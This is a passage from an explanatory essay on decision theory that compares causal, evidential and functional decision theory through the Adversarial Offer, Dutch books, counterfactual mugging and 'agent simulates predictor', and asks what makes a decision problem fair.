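In their scenario, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. If she expected him to buy the first box, only the second has money in it, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both do. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and they both know this. The buyer can't decide by flipping a coin or by any other method whose result she can't foresee.

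Whichever box he buys, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3. On average the seller makes

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

on each sale, and the buyer loses the same amount. He could have kept his dollar by declining. An EDT agent sees that buying is worth −$0.25 to her and declines, and so does an FDT agent.

A CDT agent buys. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Then:

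P(money in box 1) = *p*₀ + *p*₂

P(money in box 2) = *p*₀ + *p*₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums total 1 + *p*₀, and at least one of the sums must be a half or more. The corresponding box looks worth at least $1.50 to him, so he expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it. His choice can't affect yesterday's prediction, so by CDT, he should buy the box.

Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he bought is 75% likely to be empty, because his purchase is evidence about her prediction.

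The seller doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. A CDT buyer always takes one of the boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a seller who is right with probability ½ + ε can profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 51% accuracy, she could use $2.02. The buyer would value one of the boxes at $1.01 or more, and the seller would pay out an average of about 99 cents for every dollar she took.

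One reader of the paper suggested an everyday version. Somebody offers to play rock-paper-scissors with you, paying you $6 if you win and taking $5 if you lose. You know from experience that they beat you 40% of the time and lose to you 30% of the time, so you should expect to lose 20 cents a game. But whatever you believe about their next throw, the CDT values of rock, paper and scissors add up to $1, so at least one looks worth 33 cents or more. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a real opponent of this kind, an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost.

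Newcomb's problem involves no comparable loss. A CDT agent gains less than a one-boxer, but she still gains money, and if she foresees that the opaque box will be empty, she won't pay more than $1,000 to play. A voluntary loss, meaning one the agent chooses when another option would lose nothing, is harder to excuse than a missed gain because she can't complain that she was offered too little.

### From an average loss to a certain one

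A causal theorist might object that appealing to average losses begs the question, since the dispute between EDT and CDT is about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step to the scenario. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she won't make the offer.

A CDT buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance. On Monday he treats that purchase as just another future event, so he predicts its result as an onlooker would and expects to lose $0.25. He therefore pays $0.20 to avoid it. He is now certain to have lost $0.20, though he would have lost nothing by saying no on both days. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of offers that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

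The trouble comes from the agent's expectation that he will follow CDT on Tuesday, and he would pay on Monday even if he followed EDT that day. The seller would prefer him to refuse on Monday, because she makes five cents more on average by selling him a box.

Some people hold that in a true Dutch book the bookmaker must not know more than the client. Oesterheld and Conitzer meet that condition by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and pass them to the seller, who never looks inside.

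### Why there is no recipe for voluntary loss

Skalse's method works on any theory that always permits some option. Oesterheld and Conitzer say in a footnote that no similar method can make every theory lose money voluntarily. They give no proof, but a short one is available. One example is the rule "if some option is certain to lose nothing, take it". Its followers never suffer a voluntary loss, however well the scenario's builder knows the rule. The builder can make them miss a million dollars by putting it behind another option, but they will still have the money they brought.

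This is a dreadful rule, so avoiding voluntary loss can't be all that we ask of a theory. EDT gets much the same protection without being so timid. Suppose that declining leaves an agent exactly as she was. EDT has her choose an act *a* for which

E[V | A = *a*] ≥ E[V | A = decline] = 0

If an EDT agent's probabilities match the real frequencies, people who choose as she does at least break even on average. The builder of a scenario could still make an option lose money for EDT agents who take it, but they won't take it once they know the rules.

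CDT lacks this protection because it uses the buyer's probabilities from before he takes his own choice into account, and the boxes people buy are empty more often than those probabilities suggest. The symmetry reply doesn't cover the Adversarial Offer, because a theory can avoid losing money to this seller, even though every theory has some scenario in which its followers miss a gain.

### How causal theorists answer

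Some deny that the seller could predict a CDT agent well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that most people are at least a little predictable, and that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. If following CDT required being unpredictable, no deterministic program could follow it.

A CDT buyer who can toss a coin to choose between the boxes never strictly prefers to do so, because tossing is worth no more than the better of the two boxes. Some buyers might still toss when they are indifferent, but a seller who can see the toss can deter them by emptying both boxes whenever it happens. Tossing then causes a loss, so a CDT buyer chooses without the coin, and the original argument applies to him again.

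Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer attack. He requires an option to be ratifiable, and neither buying a box nor declining is. Once the agent is set on one box, the other looks more likely to be full, and if she is set on declining, both boxes are probably full. Schwarz concludes that she should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she buys the full box half the time and makes 50 cents on average, which is more than an EDT agent makes.

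If the seller can foresee it, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is still better than buying, though he could understand someone who thought rationality doesn't settle the matter. CDT doesn't recommend buying in either case, so he doesn't think it permits choices that add up to a sure loss. This answers the charge that CDT gives bad advice, but it leaves an agent facing a good predictor with either no advice or an intuition that CDT doesn't yet explain.

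Schwarz is more troubled by a case of Gallow's. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle (A for B, B for C, C for A). A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects her to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before it. Suppose she picks A. If the predictor expects her to keep it, A is empty and B contains $100. If it expects her to swap, A contains the debt and B is empty. Either way B is worth $100 more than A, so a CDT agent swaps. If the prediction is right, she ends up $60 poorer, while an EDT agent keeps her first box and breaks even. Schwarz thinks the setup favours EDT agents, much as Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor puts the debt in the first box of anyone it expects to swap.

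Other repairs change how CDT handles risk or uncertainty. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, considers a game called the Frustrater, in which an agent can take either an envelope holding $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one box, all $100 is in the other, and if it expected her to take the envelope, each box holds $50. At least one box always looks worth $50 or more to a CDT agent, so she takes a box and usually finds it empty. Solomon lets the agent give less weight to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring its probability. If she thinks it 50% likely that the predictor expected the envelope and 25% likely that it expected each box, she then values each box at $31.25 and takes the envelope.

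The same weighting gives some protection from the Adversarial Offer, but an accurate seller can still profit. A buyer who thinks each box is 50% likely to be full now values a box at −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25, so he declines. If the seller raises the prize to $5, at least one box is worth $0.25 or more to him net of the price, whatever he believes about her prediction, so he buys. A seller who is right 90% of the time then pays out an average of 50 cents for each dollar she takes.

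Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a better repair. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. He judges each option by the set that is worst for it. He then declines to buy, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The drawbacks are that the theory is more pessimistic and no longer relies on a single set of probabilities.

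They are less impressed by a version of CDT on which an agent follows whatever plan she would have committed to at the start. She refuses to pay on Monday but still buys a box when there is only one decision to make. Like Gauthier's proposal, this version makes the answer to Newcomb's problem depend on when the plan starts. If an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint on Thursday, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday, she could take one box under this theory. Without the peppermint decision, the plan would start after the scan and she would take two.

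A causal theorist might instead accept the sure loss. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, rejects CDT but agrees that a rational person can lose money over a series of choices. In his example, a CDT agent first takes both boxes in a small Newcomb game and then bets that the predictor was right. She is certain to lose $15, although another pair of choices would have guaranteed her a gain of $25. Her earlier and later selves have different information and face a kind of prisoner's dilemma, and Spencer thinks each chooses rationally.

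That excuse doesn't apply to another of his cases. An agent chooses between a room where she gets $35 and a room where she plays the Frustrater. A CDT agent expects to pick an empty box in the second room, so she takes the $35, although the envelope there would have guaranteed her $40. By CDT's own way of valuing whole plans, her earlier and later selves agree that every plan for the second room beats taking the $35, so no conflict between them explains her choice. The same is true of the buyer on Monday, since by those values both of his selves rank buying one of the boxes above paying to avoid the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the related point that nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to change what he controls.

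### Do EDT and FDT agents lose money too?

EDT's protection covers only single choices in which declining is certain to lose nothing. XOR blackmail isn't such a choice, because an agent who refuses to pay learns from her refusal that her house has termites. The blackmailer makes $1,000 from every EDT agent with a sound house and nothing from CDT or FDT agents, so the argument about incentives applies to EDT too. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) uses a blackmail case to illustrate causal reasoning, and notes that CDT avoids many of EDT's pitfalls.

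EDT agents can also suffer a certain loss over two steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance of termites and an EDT agent knows she will pay if the letter comes. She then expects to lose $900 on average to the blackmailer, so she would accept an advance offer to block the letter for $800. If she refused both this offer and the blackmailer, she would be $800 better off, with or without termites.

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that EDT's advice also changes over time in cases like this. They think the change is more excusable for EDT than for CDT, because the agent's evidence changes in between, for example when a letter arrives. That explains why she changes her mind, but she is still $800 poorer. They also say that philosophers need to do more work on what we can infer from scenarios with several decisions. The single offer on Tuesday is therefore better evidence against CDT than the version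 with a guaranteed loss, because that version has a counterpart for EDT.

FDT agents refuse both the seller and the blackmailer. Whether they ever lose money voluntarily depends on when we start counting. In Parfit's story, an FDT agent who has already reached the city pays the driver $1,000, although she could walk away and keep it. If we count from her arrival, she loses the money voluntarily and the driver profits, but if we start in the desert, she has paid $1,000 to save her life.

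## What makes a decision problem fair?

When a scenario makes a theory look bad, the theory's defenders often call the scenario unfair. This reply is weak unless they can define fairness without first checking how their own theory does in the scenario. Several people have tried to define a class of fair problems. Each definition has to classify scenarios in which a predictor pays people for following a particular theory, as well as Newcomb's problem, diagonal scenarios, and counterfactual mugging.

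### Acts and dispositions

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky calls a problem action-determined if the agent's payoff depends only on what she does. In the wider class of decision-determined problems, the payoff may also depend on what she would do or how likely she is to do it.

A choice between boxes labelled $10 and $5 is action-determined, but Newcomb's problem isn't, at least if the predictor can make mistakes. Suppose the predictor fails to foresee that a committed one-boxer will have a moment of weakness and take both boxes. She gets $1,001,000, while a committed two-boxer, who does the same thing, usually gets $1,000. Their payoffs differ because their dispositions differ. If the predictor is perfect, nobody has an unforeseen lapse, so everyone who takes the same boxes gets the same amount. This is why a version in which the predictor runs the agent's program can count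 as extensional.

In Nozick's original story, the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by something like a coin toss. Two people can then both take only the opaque box and get different amounts, because one of them tossed a coin. The payoff still depends only on how likely each of them was to take one box, so the problem is decision-determined.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards only agents that follow "alphabetical decision theory", which tells them to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If two agents were equally certain to choose the same option, one because of the alphabet and the other because of CDT, only the first would be paid. The problem is therefore neither action-determined nor decision-determined.

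A causal theorist may say that Newcomb's predictor similarly favors followers of EDT and FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the payout doesn't depend on how an agent reaches a decision, and that any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. They add that we already know alphabetical decision theory is bad, because it does badly in almost every other case. A causal theorist can't dismiss Newcomb's problem by assuming that one-boxing is irrational, since that is the question in dispute.

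A further, practical reason to prefer the wider class is that people respond to one another's dispositions all the time. The driver in Parfit's story rescues only people who would pay. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post in defence of FDT, gives the more ordinary example of an employer who hires only people she expects not to slack off. Comparing theories only on action-determined problems would mean ignoring such cases.

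### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, published this case in 2009. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it expects she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor has explained all this and is asking for the money.

Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth

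½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and being disposed to refuse is worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs $100. CDT and EDT agents refuse. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* notes that an EDT agent would pay if she had a chance to bind herself before learning how the coin fell. TDT agents refuse as well, and according to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, failures of this kind are why UDT and FDT superseded TDT. A UDT agent pays because she follows the policy that looked best before the toss. An FDT agent pays too if she chooses a whole policy rather than a single act, which is the version of the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

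When the coin lands heads, the agent does nothing and her payoff depends on what she would have done on tails, so the whole gamble isn't action-determined. It is decision-determined only if an agent's disposition includes how she would respond to requests that nobody makes.

Daniel Hintze's *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014) compares theories by the sets of problems they handle well. One theory dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does, and on some where the other does badly. Hintze argues that TDT dominates both CDT and EDT, and that UDT dominates TDT.

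This result depends on Hintze's measure of success, expected utility before the agent enters the problem. On that measure, counterfactual mugging is worth $4,950 to a UDT agent and nothing to a TDT agent. If success is measured from the moment the predictor asks for money, the TDT agent does better by $100, and UDT no longer dominates. The result also needs some limit on which problems count, because UDT would not dominate if they included a predictor that paid only TDT agents.

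### The definition in the FDT paper

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves "in the dilemma at hand". They think one theory might match or beat all its rivals in fair problems, if somebody can make the definition precise.

They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to its forecast of what the agent will do. But a causal theorist can say that the contents of the box depend on what the predictor did yesterday, not on what the agent does today. Causal and functional theorists may interpret "depends" differently, just as they do the "if" in the formula for expected utility, so they could both accept the definition and still disagree about whether Newcomb's problem meets it.

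Counterfactual mugging reveals another gap in the definition, which doesn't specify when a dilemma begins. If it begins with the request for $100, the outcome depends only on whether the agent pays, and agents who refuse end up $100 richer. If it begins before the coin toss, the outcome depends only on the agent's policy, and agents who would pay do better. Both versions seem fair, but FDT loses the first and wins the second.

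Yudkowsky and Soares evidently prefer the earlier starting point. Suppose the blackmailer in their mechanical blackmail case mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. A policy of refusing then costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. Fiona, their FDT agent, refuses whenever *e* is below 0.1%. She refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

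| Is it in the class? | Predictor pays by theory | Newcomb's problem (fallible predictor) | Skalse's two boxes | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-determined | No | No | Yes | Only if it starts with the request |
| Decision-determined | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if dispositions cover requests nobody makes |
| Fair, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from either starting point |

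Skalse's scenario passes every test in the table. Every agent finds the same money in the same boxes, so the payoff depends only on which box she takes. The scenario therefore belongs to the narrowest class, action-determined problems, on which CDT is supposed to be optimal. CDT is optimal on these problems if the agent knows what each act will bring, but in the version of the scenario built to defeat CDT, she can't settle on what that is.

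Requiring accurate beliefs doesn't protect FDT either. In the version built to defeat FDT, Fiona correctly believes that she will take the transparent box and that the opaque one contains $2,000. She takes the transparent box anyway, because she thinks the opaque one would have been empty if FDT had recommended it. Her beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her act, yet she leaves with $1,000 less than a CDT agent.

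### Comparing Fiona with Carl

Yudkowsky and Soares noticed this problem and suggested a fix. They describe a game that punishes anyone who acts as Fiona would. They think we should compare how she does in that game with how Carl, their CDT agent, does in a game that punishes anyone who acts as he would, rather than comparing the two in the same game. Each agent always loses their own game, so the comparison favors neither theory.

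The repair matters more in the variant of Newcomb's problem where the predictor simulates a follower of a named theory and ignores the real agent:

| | Fiona gets | Carl gets |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor simulates an FDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor simulates a CDT agent | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Carl does better than Fiona in the first game and ties with her in the second. With the repair, we compare Fiona's $1,000,000 in the first game with Carl's $1,000 in the second, so she wins. But they would get the same amounts in the ordinary Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor that simulates whoever is playing. A causal theorist who thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair to CDT therefore has no reason to accept this repair.

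*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses symmetry differently. It considers "Newcomb's Revenge", in which the predictor makes a simulated agent believe that she faces Newcomb's problem, then gives the real agent a million dollars if the simulated one took both boxes. CDT agents get $1,001,000 and FDT agents get $1,000. "Newcomb's Apology" reverses these amounts. If we give the two problems equal weight, they cancel out, and only problems without such deception affect the ranking. The post applies the same reasoning to games that pay people for their theory.

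This is a reasonable way to deal with arbitrary bribes, although the equal weights still need a justification. It doesn't work for the pair of games in the table. Adding up the columns gives Carl $1,002,000 and Fiona $1,001,000, so the mirror images don't cancel. The method puts CDT slightly ahead, while Yudkowsky and Soares's repair puts FDT far ahead.

The repair gives an answer to Schwarz's story about the miserable parent. We would compare his FDT agent, whose father also followed FDT, with a CDT agent whose father followed CDT. That CDT agent would probably never exist, which in the story is worse than being miserable, so FDT does better. Schwarz could reply that this changes his story, because he asked how two people with the same father should choose and the repair gives them different fathers.

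Yudkowsky and Soares didn't know a general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another, or whether a match always exists. If the rules name FDT, one can substitute another theory's name. But the problem's designer could write a program that reaches the same answer as FDT without mentioning it, and someone would have to recognise the program as a stand-in for Fiona before replacing it. No general method can tell whether two programs always give the same answers. A program might also agree with FDT only in this scenario, and then it isn't clear which program should replace it for Carl.

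It is also unclear when to make the replacement. If Carl plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who happens to follow FDT, his payoff depends on what FDT recommends, but few people would call the game unfair or insist that he play against a CDT agent instead.

### When the agent is smarter than the predictor

The hardest case for these definitions is "agent simulates predictor", which Gary Drescher devised and Vladimir Slepnev posted on LessWrong in 2011. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run her program, so it relies on general reasoning about how she makes decisions. She runs the predictor's program before choosing.

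Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem can simulate the predictor. Once she has calculated its forecast, the forecast no longer seems to depend on her decision, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whether the opaque box is full or empty. The predictor can work out that she will reason this way without repeating her calculations, so it leaves the box empty and she gets $1,000. A simpler agent who can't simulate the predictor, and just takes the opaque box, gets $1,000,000.

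One reader of Slepnev's post asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on a long calculation would leave her with only $1,000. Another answered that having the result does no harm, but that she would have to ignore it when choosing, and the theories of the time gave her no way to do that. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a formal model by Slepnev in which either side can predict the other. One side has more computing power, and the other has stronger axioms, from which it can prove that its opponent's axioms are sound. In the first of the post's two cases, an agent using a proof-based version of UDT takes one box, and in the second it takes both. So greater computing power doesn't always hurt the agent.

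Wei Dai's bargaining game illustrates the difficulty. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against a UDT agent who can simulate her perfectly. She doesn't understand UDT very well, but she knows that it will predict her, so she writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this and writes 1, because anything higher would leave it with nothing. It gets $1 and she gets $9, even though it is the better predictor.

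In 2018 Chris Leong asked on LessWrong whether "agent simulates predictor" is a fair problem. The FDT paper defends Newcomb's problem by arguing that only the agent's decision matters, not how she reaches it. In Leong's case the method matters too, because the predictor can follow a short argument but not a long simulation. An agent who takes one box for a simple reason finds a million dollars, but one who takes it after a huge calculation may find it empty, so the problem is not decision-determined.

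Dai thought that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that this problem does so for bargaining, much as Newcomb's problem does for cooperation. Leong replied that real life can be unfair, and that in some games the other players have a reason to gang up on anyone who becomes too clever. Dai saw no reason to define a class of fair problems that excluded one that might be solvable, unless the aim was to excuse a theory for not solving it.

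They also disagreed about whether a theory that did well on such problems would have to do badly on others. Leong suspected that it would. Dai suggested combining two theories under a higher-level theory, which would first identify the kind of problem the agent is facing and then follow whichever of the two is better at it. This could cover any two kinds of problem that the agent can tell apart, but the combination would still have a diagonal scenario of its own.

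In the same discussion, Slepnev agreed with Leong that "agent simulates predictor" doesn't seem fair in spirit. Slepnev had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, one based on single-player games, one on formulas in provability logic, and one on programs with a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. The problem fits none of these classes. With a halting oracle, for example, neither the agent nor the predictor can run out of time, so the difficulty doesn't arise. Slepnev had found no such class for ordinary programs and called this an open question.

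### Judging theories over the long run

Another participant argued that the problem does look fair if the agent faces it many times, and both she and the predictor know what happened in all the earlier rounds. The predictor in this version is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time. If the agent keeps following the same policy, the predictor eventually learns that policy, even if it can't understand her source code, so in the end only her policy matters. This is the idea behind asymptotic decision theory, which judges an agent by how she does in the long run.

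In Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent chooses a policy after only a little thought and sticks to it even if she later has time to calculate the forecast. This lets her take one box for a reason that a weaker predictor can follow. But someone has to decide how much thought is enough. If she chooses too early, she may pick a poor policy, and if she waits too long, she may already know the forecast.

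Repetition can also remove the disagreement that the case was meant to test. Suppose the predictor in a series of Newcomb problems expects the agent to do whatever she did last time. Taking both boxes then gains her $1,000 now and costs her $1,000,000 in the next round. Even a CDT agent takes one box, unless she values money in the next round at less than a thousandth of money now. Because her act causes the next forecast, this series can't show whether she should also take one box when she will play only once.

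Vanessa Kosoy has a more basic objection to the usual method. Decision theorists generally assume that the agent already has a model of her situation, such as a map of what causes what, and then ask how she should choose. Kosoy thinks the problem of learning the model can't be separated from the problem of using it. If she is right, the FDT paper's requirement of accurate beliefs leaves out much of the difficulty, because whether a problem is fair would depend partly on whether an agent could have learned how it works.

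Aryal and colleagues hold that CDT and EDT both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. Their learners use the infra-Bayesian theory that Kosoy helped to develop, but their test doesn't meet Kosoy's objection because their agent had nothing to learn.

### Does each theory get its own class?

Kosoy has described the goal as a theory that is optimal on the widest possible natural class of problems. On this account, CDT is optimal for action-determined problems, and UDT is supposed to be optimal for decision-determined ones. A sceptic will notice that each theory has a class that suits it. If causal theorists may not restrict the comparison to action-determined problems, it isn't obvious why defenders of UDT and FDT may restrict it to decision-determined ones.

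Defenders of the decision-determined class can answer that it contains all the action-determined problems, so a theory that was best on the wider class would also be best on the narrower one. But diagonal scenarios show that no theory is best on either class as defined. And if a wider class is always better, we should also include "agent simulates predictor", which the definition of decision-determined problems leaves out.

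A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* offers a definition that favours CDT. Under this definition, a problem is unfair if it punishes people for choosing the most useful option in their situation, meaning the one that causes the best results. Newcomb's problem is then unfair, because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose the more useful option. This definition is no more arbitrary than the one in the FDT paper, but it assumes that CDT is right about which option is best.

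The post's own class of problems may not separate the theories at all. It requires that everyone know what simulations might exist and that a simulated agent have the same information as a real one. Another commenter points out that a CDT agent who might be the simulation would then take one box too, much as Neal argued.

A different complaint comes from an online discussion of the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who follows a theory like FDT or UDT might accept a demand for $9 out of $10 if it were written on a rock, since refusing wouldn't change the demand. The same responder would reject that demand from a player who made it only because she expected the responder to give in. One defender of these theories called the game unfair because the payoff depends on what is making the demand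 and not just on the amount. A critic replied that it is odd to try to prove the theory best on a class of fair problems that excludes playing against the theory's own followers.

### The right act and the right sort of person

MacAskill, who wrote the Bomb case, suggests that the two sides may be evaluating different things. A causal theorist can say that defecting against a twin is the right act, and also that someone who cooperates is the right sort of person to be. On this view, if FDT agents get rich in a class of problems, that shows at most that it is good to be an FDT agent, not that an FDT agent chooses correctly once she is in the problem. *Coherent care* attributes a similar view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, that UDT gives a different answer from EDT because it applies EDT's standard to policies instead of acts.

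*Coherent care* rejects this reconciliation. One difficulty is that an agent who accepts both judgements must still pay or refuse when the predictor asks for her $100. If she pays, she accepts that the verdict on policies should guide her act, and if she refuses, she isn't the sort of person she thinks it best to be. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, gives priority to the act, as in his blackmail objection.

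MacAskill's Bomb case meets the informal definition of a fair problem, since the predictor responds only to what it expects the agent to do. FDT's advice to take the box with the bomb in it therefore can't be blamed on an unfair problem. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* replies that Bomb differs from counterfactual mugging only in having higher stakes. In both, the agent accepts a sure loss because the policy that requires it was a good one to have. The post compares Bomb to a Newcomb problem in which the second box holds one cent and the first holds eternal bliss if the predictor expected one-boxing. Two-boxing would look just as absurd in that case.

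The two cases also differ in how often an agent's policy leads to the bad outcome. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor has made no mistake, and half of all agents who would pay can expect to be asked. An agent who would take the box on the left finds a bomb in it only if the predictor was wrong about her, which happens once in a trillion trillion cases. MacAskill can say that she has excellent evidence that she is in one of those cases and should act on it. A defender of FDT can say that the policy leads to harm so rarely that the harm hardly counts. Both can accept that the problem is fair, because their disagreement is about whether to judge her choice from before the prediction or from the moment she sees the bomb.

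## Which problems should a fair comparison include?

A definition of fairness excludes some problems, but it leaves open which of the rest belong in a comparison and how much each should count. That would hardly matter if one theory did best on all of them. Greene suspects that none does, even among problems where the agent has accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and where the payoffs don't depend on which theory she follows. There are eight main kinds of problem to choose from:

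| Class | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choices without predictors | Boxes labelled $10 and $5 | Whether a theory gets ordinary choices right |
| Misleading correlations | Smoking lesion, XOR blackmail | Whether its followers pay for good news |
| Predictors of a single act | Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus | How they do when someone forecasts their choice |
| Predictors of a policy | Transparent Newcomb, Bomb | Whether they keep to a policy after seeing something |
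| Copies and other reasoners | Prisoner's dilemma against a twin | Whether they can coordinate |
| Repeated offers | Adversarial Offer with an advance fee | Whether somebody can drain them of money |
| Limited computing power | Bets on remote digits of π | What they do when they can't finish a calculation |
| Diagonal scenarios | Skalse's two boxes | How much they lose when someone builds a game against them |

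### Arguments for and against each class

Choices without predictors are worth including, even though CDT, EDT and FDT agree about almost all of them, because they expose bad rules that happen to do well elsewhere. A reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the 2012 post in which drnickbone presented the ten-box problem, imagines an agent who always does the opposite of what a traditional rationalist would do. This agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but fails badly when choosing between different amounts of cake.

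Greene thinks a fair comparison must include problems with misleading correlations. His two basic tests for a success-first theory are whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares would replace the lesion case, which defenders of EDT reject, with XOR blackmail and what they call the Cosmic Ray Problem, a choice between $1 and $100 that a cosmic ray can reverse. Both test for the same weakness as the lesion case.

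The main objection to Newcomb's problem is that it could never happen. The philosopher J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits the whole description, and in 2018 José Luis Bermúdez challenged anyone to explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires. Neal responds with a predictor that relies on ordinary statistical patterns and is only moderately accurate. His conditions would make a good checklist for a tester. People must have plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled, each person must play only once, and the predictor must be about equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. The rules for recruiting players must not exclude everyone who would one-box or everyone who would two-box.

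Greene notes that the standard Death in Damascus case doesn't favour any theory, because nearly everyone dies whichever one they follow. It separates theories only if one city is more pleasant, so that some agents spend their last day in the worse one. Yudkowsky and Soares's $1,000 charge for fleeing has the same effect. Either version is harder to use for comparing acts, because the apparent effect of each act keeps changing as the agent deliberates.

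Greene also wants predictors who respond to what an agent would do after seeing something, because success only when the box is closed is weak evidence for a theory. Others find the successful behaviour absurd. Greene reports that Frank Arntzenius called people who would leave the visible $1,000 behind "insane". The practical argument for this class of problems is that employers and drivers do guess how people will behave later, but a commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* doubts that this helps FDT. An ordinary driver in Parfit's desert would go by things like the hitchhiker's facial expression. Her expression may be a good clue to her decision without running the same procedure, and FDT would then recommend that she not pay. A realistic version of this class might therefore favour FDT much less than the usual one does.

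When a problem includes copies of the agent or other reasoners, the agent's score depends on who they are, so a tester has to specify them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. Two FDT agents cooperate, while two CDT agents defect. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe ten people who can each spend $1,000 to vote and will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. Ten FDT agents vote and gain $999,000 each. Ten CDT agents who know one another's theory, and don't already expect the others to vote, stay home and get nothing. But a CDT agent who was confident that the other nine would vote, whatever their theory, would vote too.

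Neal argues that CDT gives the right answer in both kinds of case, at least under the usual assumptions, which leave out most people's real motives for cooperating or voting. A commenter on *How can we compare decision theories?* raises a more general difficulty. Many games have several stable outcomes, and the one the players reach depends on bargaining. The commenter doubts that any theory of individual choice can settle that.

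The argument for including repeated offers is that somebody may have a reason to make them. Such cases can test the principle, discussed by Schwarz, that if a plan would be a rational choice as a whole, the agent should be able to carry out every step rationally. Schwarz finds that an attractive form of CDT violates this principle in a variant of Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance", a Newcomb game followed by a bet on whether the predictor was right. Neal objects that nobody could set up Newcomb insurance without fantastic technology. EDT agents can also lose money over two steps, as in XOR blackmail with an advance offer to block the letter, so a comparison that includes such a case against CDT should include one against EDT.

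Yudkowsky and Soares leave out limits on computing power because they expect limited agents to show much the same strengths and weaknesses as ideal ones. Greene wants two separate studies, one that removes the limits and one that fixes them in advance. The problem "Agent simulates predictor" is a reason to follow Greene, because extra computing power can leave an agent with less money.

Diagonal scenarios are the hardest class to justify. One of drnickbone's readers asked what anyone could learn from a game whose designer has read the theory and set out to break it. Another replied that a theory should still do as well as it can in an unfair game. Yudkowsky and Soares propose testing each theory on the game built against it, which would at least let us compare how badly each one does. This comparison would tell us little in the ten-box problem, because followers of any theory that randomises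 evenly win 10% of the time in their own game.

Even a symmetrical version of the problem, in which the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent, is open to dispute. The CDT agent ends up $1,000 ahead, but one reader pointed out that CDT agents would average almost $500,000 more if CDT recommended taking one box. The result therefore depends on whether we compare a theory with its rival or with what it could have achieved.

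### How weights change the result

In the Cosmic Ray Problem, a CDT agent takes the $100. An EDT agent who is almost sure she will choose the $1 reasons that if she finds herself taking the $100, a ray has probably hit her and she will need the $1,000 check-up. She prefers the $1 if

$100 − $1,000 × P(ray | takes $100) < $1

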